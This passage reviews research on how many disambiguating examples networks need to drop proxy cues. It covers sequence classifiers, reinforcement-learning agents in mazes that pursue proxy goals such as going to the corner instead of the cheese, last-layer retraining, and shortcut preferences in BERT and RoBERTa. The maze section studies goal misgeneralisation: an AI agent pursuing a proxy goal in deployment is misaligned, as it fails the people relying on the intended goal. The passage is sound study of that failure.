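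Adding a small number of target-only examples could also make the network worse on other sequences. As the number rose to about 2,000, or 1% of the training set, accuracy on target-only tests rose while accuracy on sequences with neither cue stayed flat or fell. Jha and colleagues suggest that the network had started to answer 1 when the number 2 was absent, a new rule that still used the proxy. Accuracy on all four kinds of sequence rose together only when more examples were added. Target-only tests alone would not have revealed the problem on sequences with neither cue.

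### Rare levels in reinforcement learning

For agents, the disambiguating examples are levels in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than a constant *C* below the best possible. Let α and β be the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, with the total reward in each level scaled between 0 and 1.

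Their first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximises the average return. Suppose training ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than β*C* of the true return there. In training, this policy loses return only in distinguishing levels, and at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α. If distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of training (α = 0.001) and all of deployment (β = 1), and *C* is 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training but more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem shows only that the training objective permits this policy. Whether an agent learns it depends on the agent's biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

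The second theorem replaces the average with regret, the gap between the policy's return in a level θ and the best possible return there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary picks the levels in which the policy's regret is highest, and training minimises regret on those levels. A policy that is optimal in every level has zero regret, so any policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare. Its average regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. The result assumes that the policy can tell which level it is in, that the adversary can choose levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

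#### Varying the share of distinguishing levels

The experiments used three simple mazes and shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. With ordinary training on random levels, agents needed these shares to pursue the true goal:

| True goal | Proxy goal | Approximate share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, usually in the corner | go to the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese, usually on a dish | go to the dish | 1% |
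| Open chests with keys | collect keys | 10% |

By comparison, 2% disambiguating examples were enough to move the network off the proxy in Langosco and colleagues' coin game. The difference between the first two mazes fits most complexity measures, because going to the corner is simpler than finding the cheese, while a dish is probably about as easy to detect as the cheese. The mazes also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

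Ordinary training generated new levels for every batch, so the number of distinguishing levels an agent had seen kept growing. But much longer training on the dish maze made agents only slightly more robust to a low share of these levels, which suggests that their share mattered more than their number.

Agents trained to minimise regret needed fewer distinguishing levels. The simpler method stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them, while the more advanced one also edits them to create similar levels. In the corner maze, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough for every regret-based method. When given the exact best possible return, the more advanced method worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested. These methods work largely by showing the agent more distinguishing levels than random sampling would, which need not change the agent's underlying preference.

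They also depend on good estimates of regret. The advanced method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests when it used the best return achieved so far in a level as its estimate of the best possible return. Agents rarely achieve a high return by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so the method underestimated regret in the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

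### Retraining only the last layer

If a network represents the intended cue but does not use it, retraining its last layer may be enough to move it off the proxy. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained an image classifier normally, then retrained only its last layer on a small set of images in which the proxy no longer predicted the label. This improved accuracy on standard benchmarks for the groups of images where accuracy was lowest. In large networks trained on ImageNet, a few minutes of this retraining also reduced reliance on background and texture.

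The method can fail when a network can fit the ordinary training data without representing the intended cue. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and labeled each pair by its photograph. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and another digit only with trucks and dogs. The network could therefore use the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and the photograph to tell a vehicle from an animal, without learning to distinguish cats from dogs in the photographs.

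On test images with every combination of digit and photograph, the network was right 49.2% of the time. It classified 99% of dogs shown with the digit 1 as cats. Retraining the last layer on freely combined images raised accuracy to 68.1%, which closed about half the gap to the 87.8% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone. Even before retraining, the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, as the training labels required. It had only partly learned to make distinctions that the digit made unnecessary, such as dog from cat.

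Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to proxies. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and obtained significantly better accuracy on the worst groups. This fits Du's suggestion that some information about the photograph disappears in the intermediate layers. A network may therefore need many disambiguating examples because it lacks a usable representation of the intended cue, rather than because it strongly prefers the proxy.

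### Comparing the numbers across studies

The shares reported in different studies are not on a common scale, because each study uses its own test of success:

| Source | Share of disambiguating examples | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 0.1% | perfect accuracy on the added type of sentence |
| Warstadt and colleagues, one billion words | 0.1% to 0.3% | the linguistic cue begins to win |
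| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training | 1% to 10% | high true return in distinguishing levels |
| Cruz and colleagues | 1%, 5% and 50%, by target | high reward on prompts with only the spurious cue |
| Shinoda and colleagues | 70% to 90% | equal scores whether or not the shortcut works |

The last row comes from *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, in which Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on reading-comprehension questions that several shortcuts could answer. When the answer was a piece of the text, the models preferred looking in the first sentence to matching words or answer types. The researchers then varied the share of questions on which a shortcut fails. For the first-sentence shortcut, BERT's scores on questions where it works and questions where it fails became equal when that share was 70%. For word matching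 and type matching, a gap remained at almost every share.

The preferred shortcut thus needed the smallest share, whereas Lovering and colleagues found that proxies need more disambiguating examples when they are easier to extract. The results could conflict because the studies test success differently. A question is probably harder when the sentence containing its answer shares few words with it, even for a reader who uses no shortcut. Equal scores would then require a network biased against word matching, so the share partly measures how hard the questions are.

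Comparisons within one study are more informative. Jha and colleagues used the same proxy, network and training set for all their targets, and disambiguating examples worked less well as the target's code length rose:

| Target cue | Code length in bits |
|---|---|
| The number 1 is present | 280 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 80,000 |
| The first number equals the last | 120,000 |
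| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 250,000 |

For the first target, one proxy-only example for every 10,000 sequences with both cues was enough. For the last, the network did not rely properly on the target even when proxy-only examples were as common as sequences with both cues, unless it also had a very large number of target-only examples. Program length cannot explain so large a difference, because each target can be computed in one line of code. Sensitivity does not explain it either. In a typical sequence that contains the target, replacing the 1 removes the first target, and replacing either of the two equal numbers removes any of the other three, so those three have about the same sensitivity.

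Code length does rank all four targets, but it depends on the learner, so it could simply reflect how hard each target is to learn. The estimates are also not very stable. In Lovering and colleagues' later measurements for the same four targets, the last two swap ranks.

In experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, code length and learning order pointed to different cues. On multiple-choice questions, the models at first relied on overlap between an answer option and the text, but later relied more on a single word that often appeared in correct options. The code was shorter when only the word was available (520 bits for BERT on one dataset) than when only overlap was (4,160 bits). Code length therefore predicted which cue the models would eventually rely on more.
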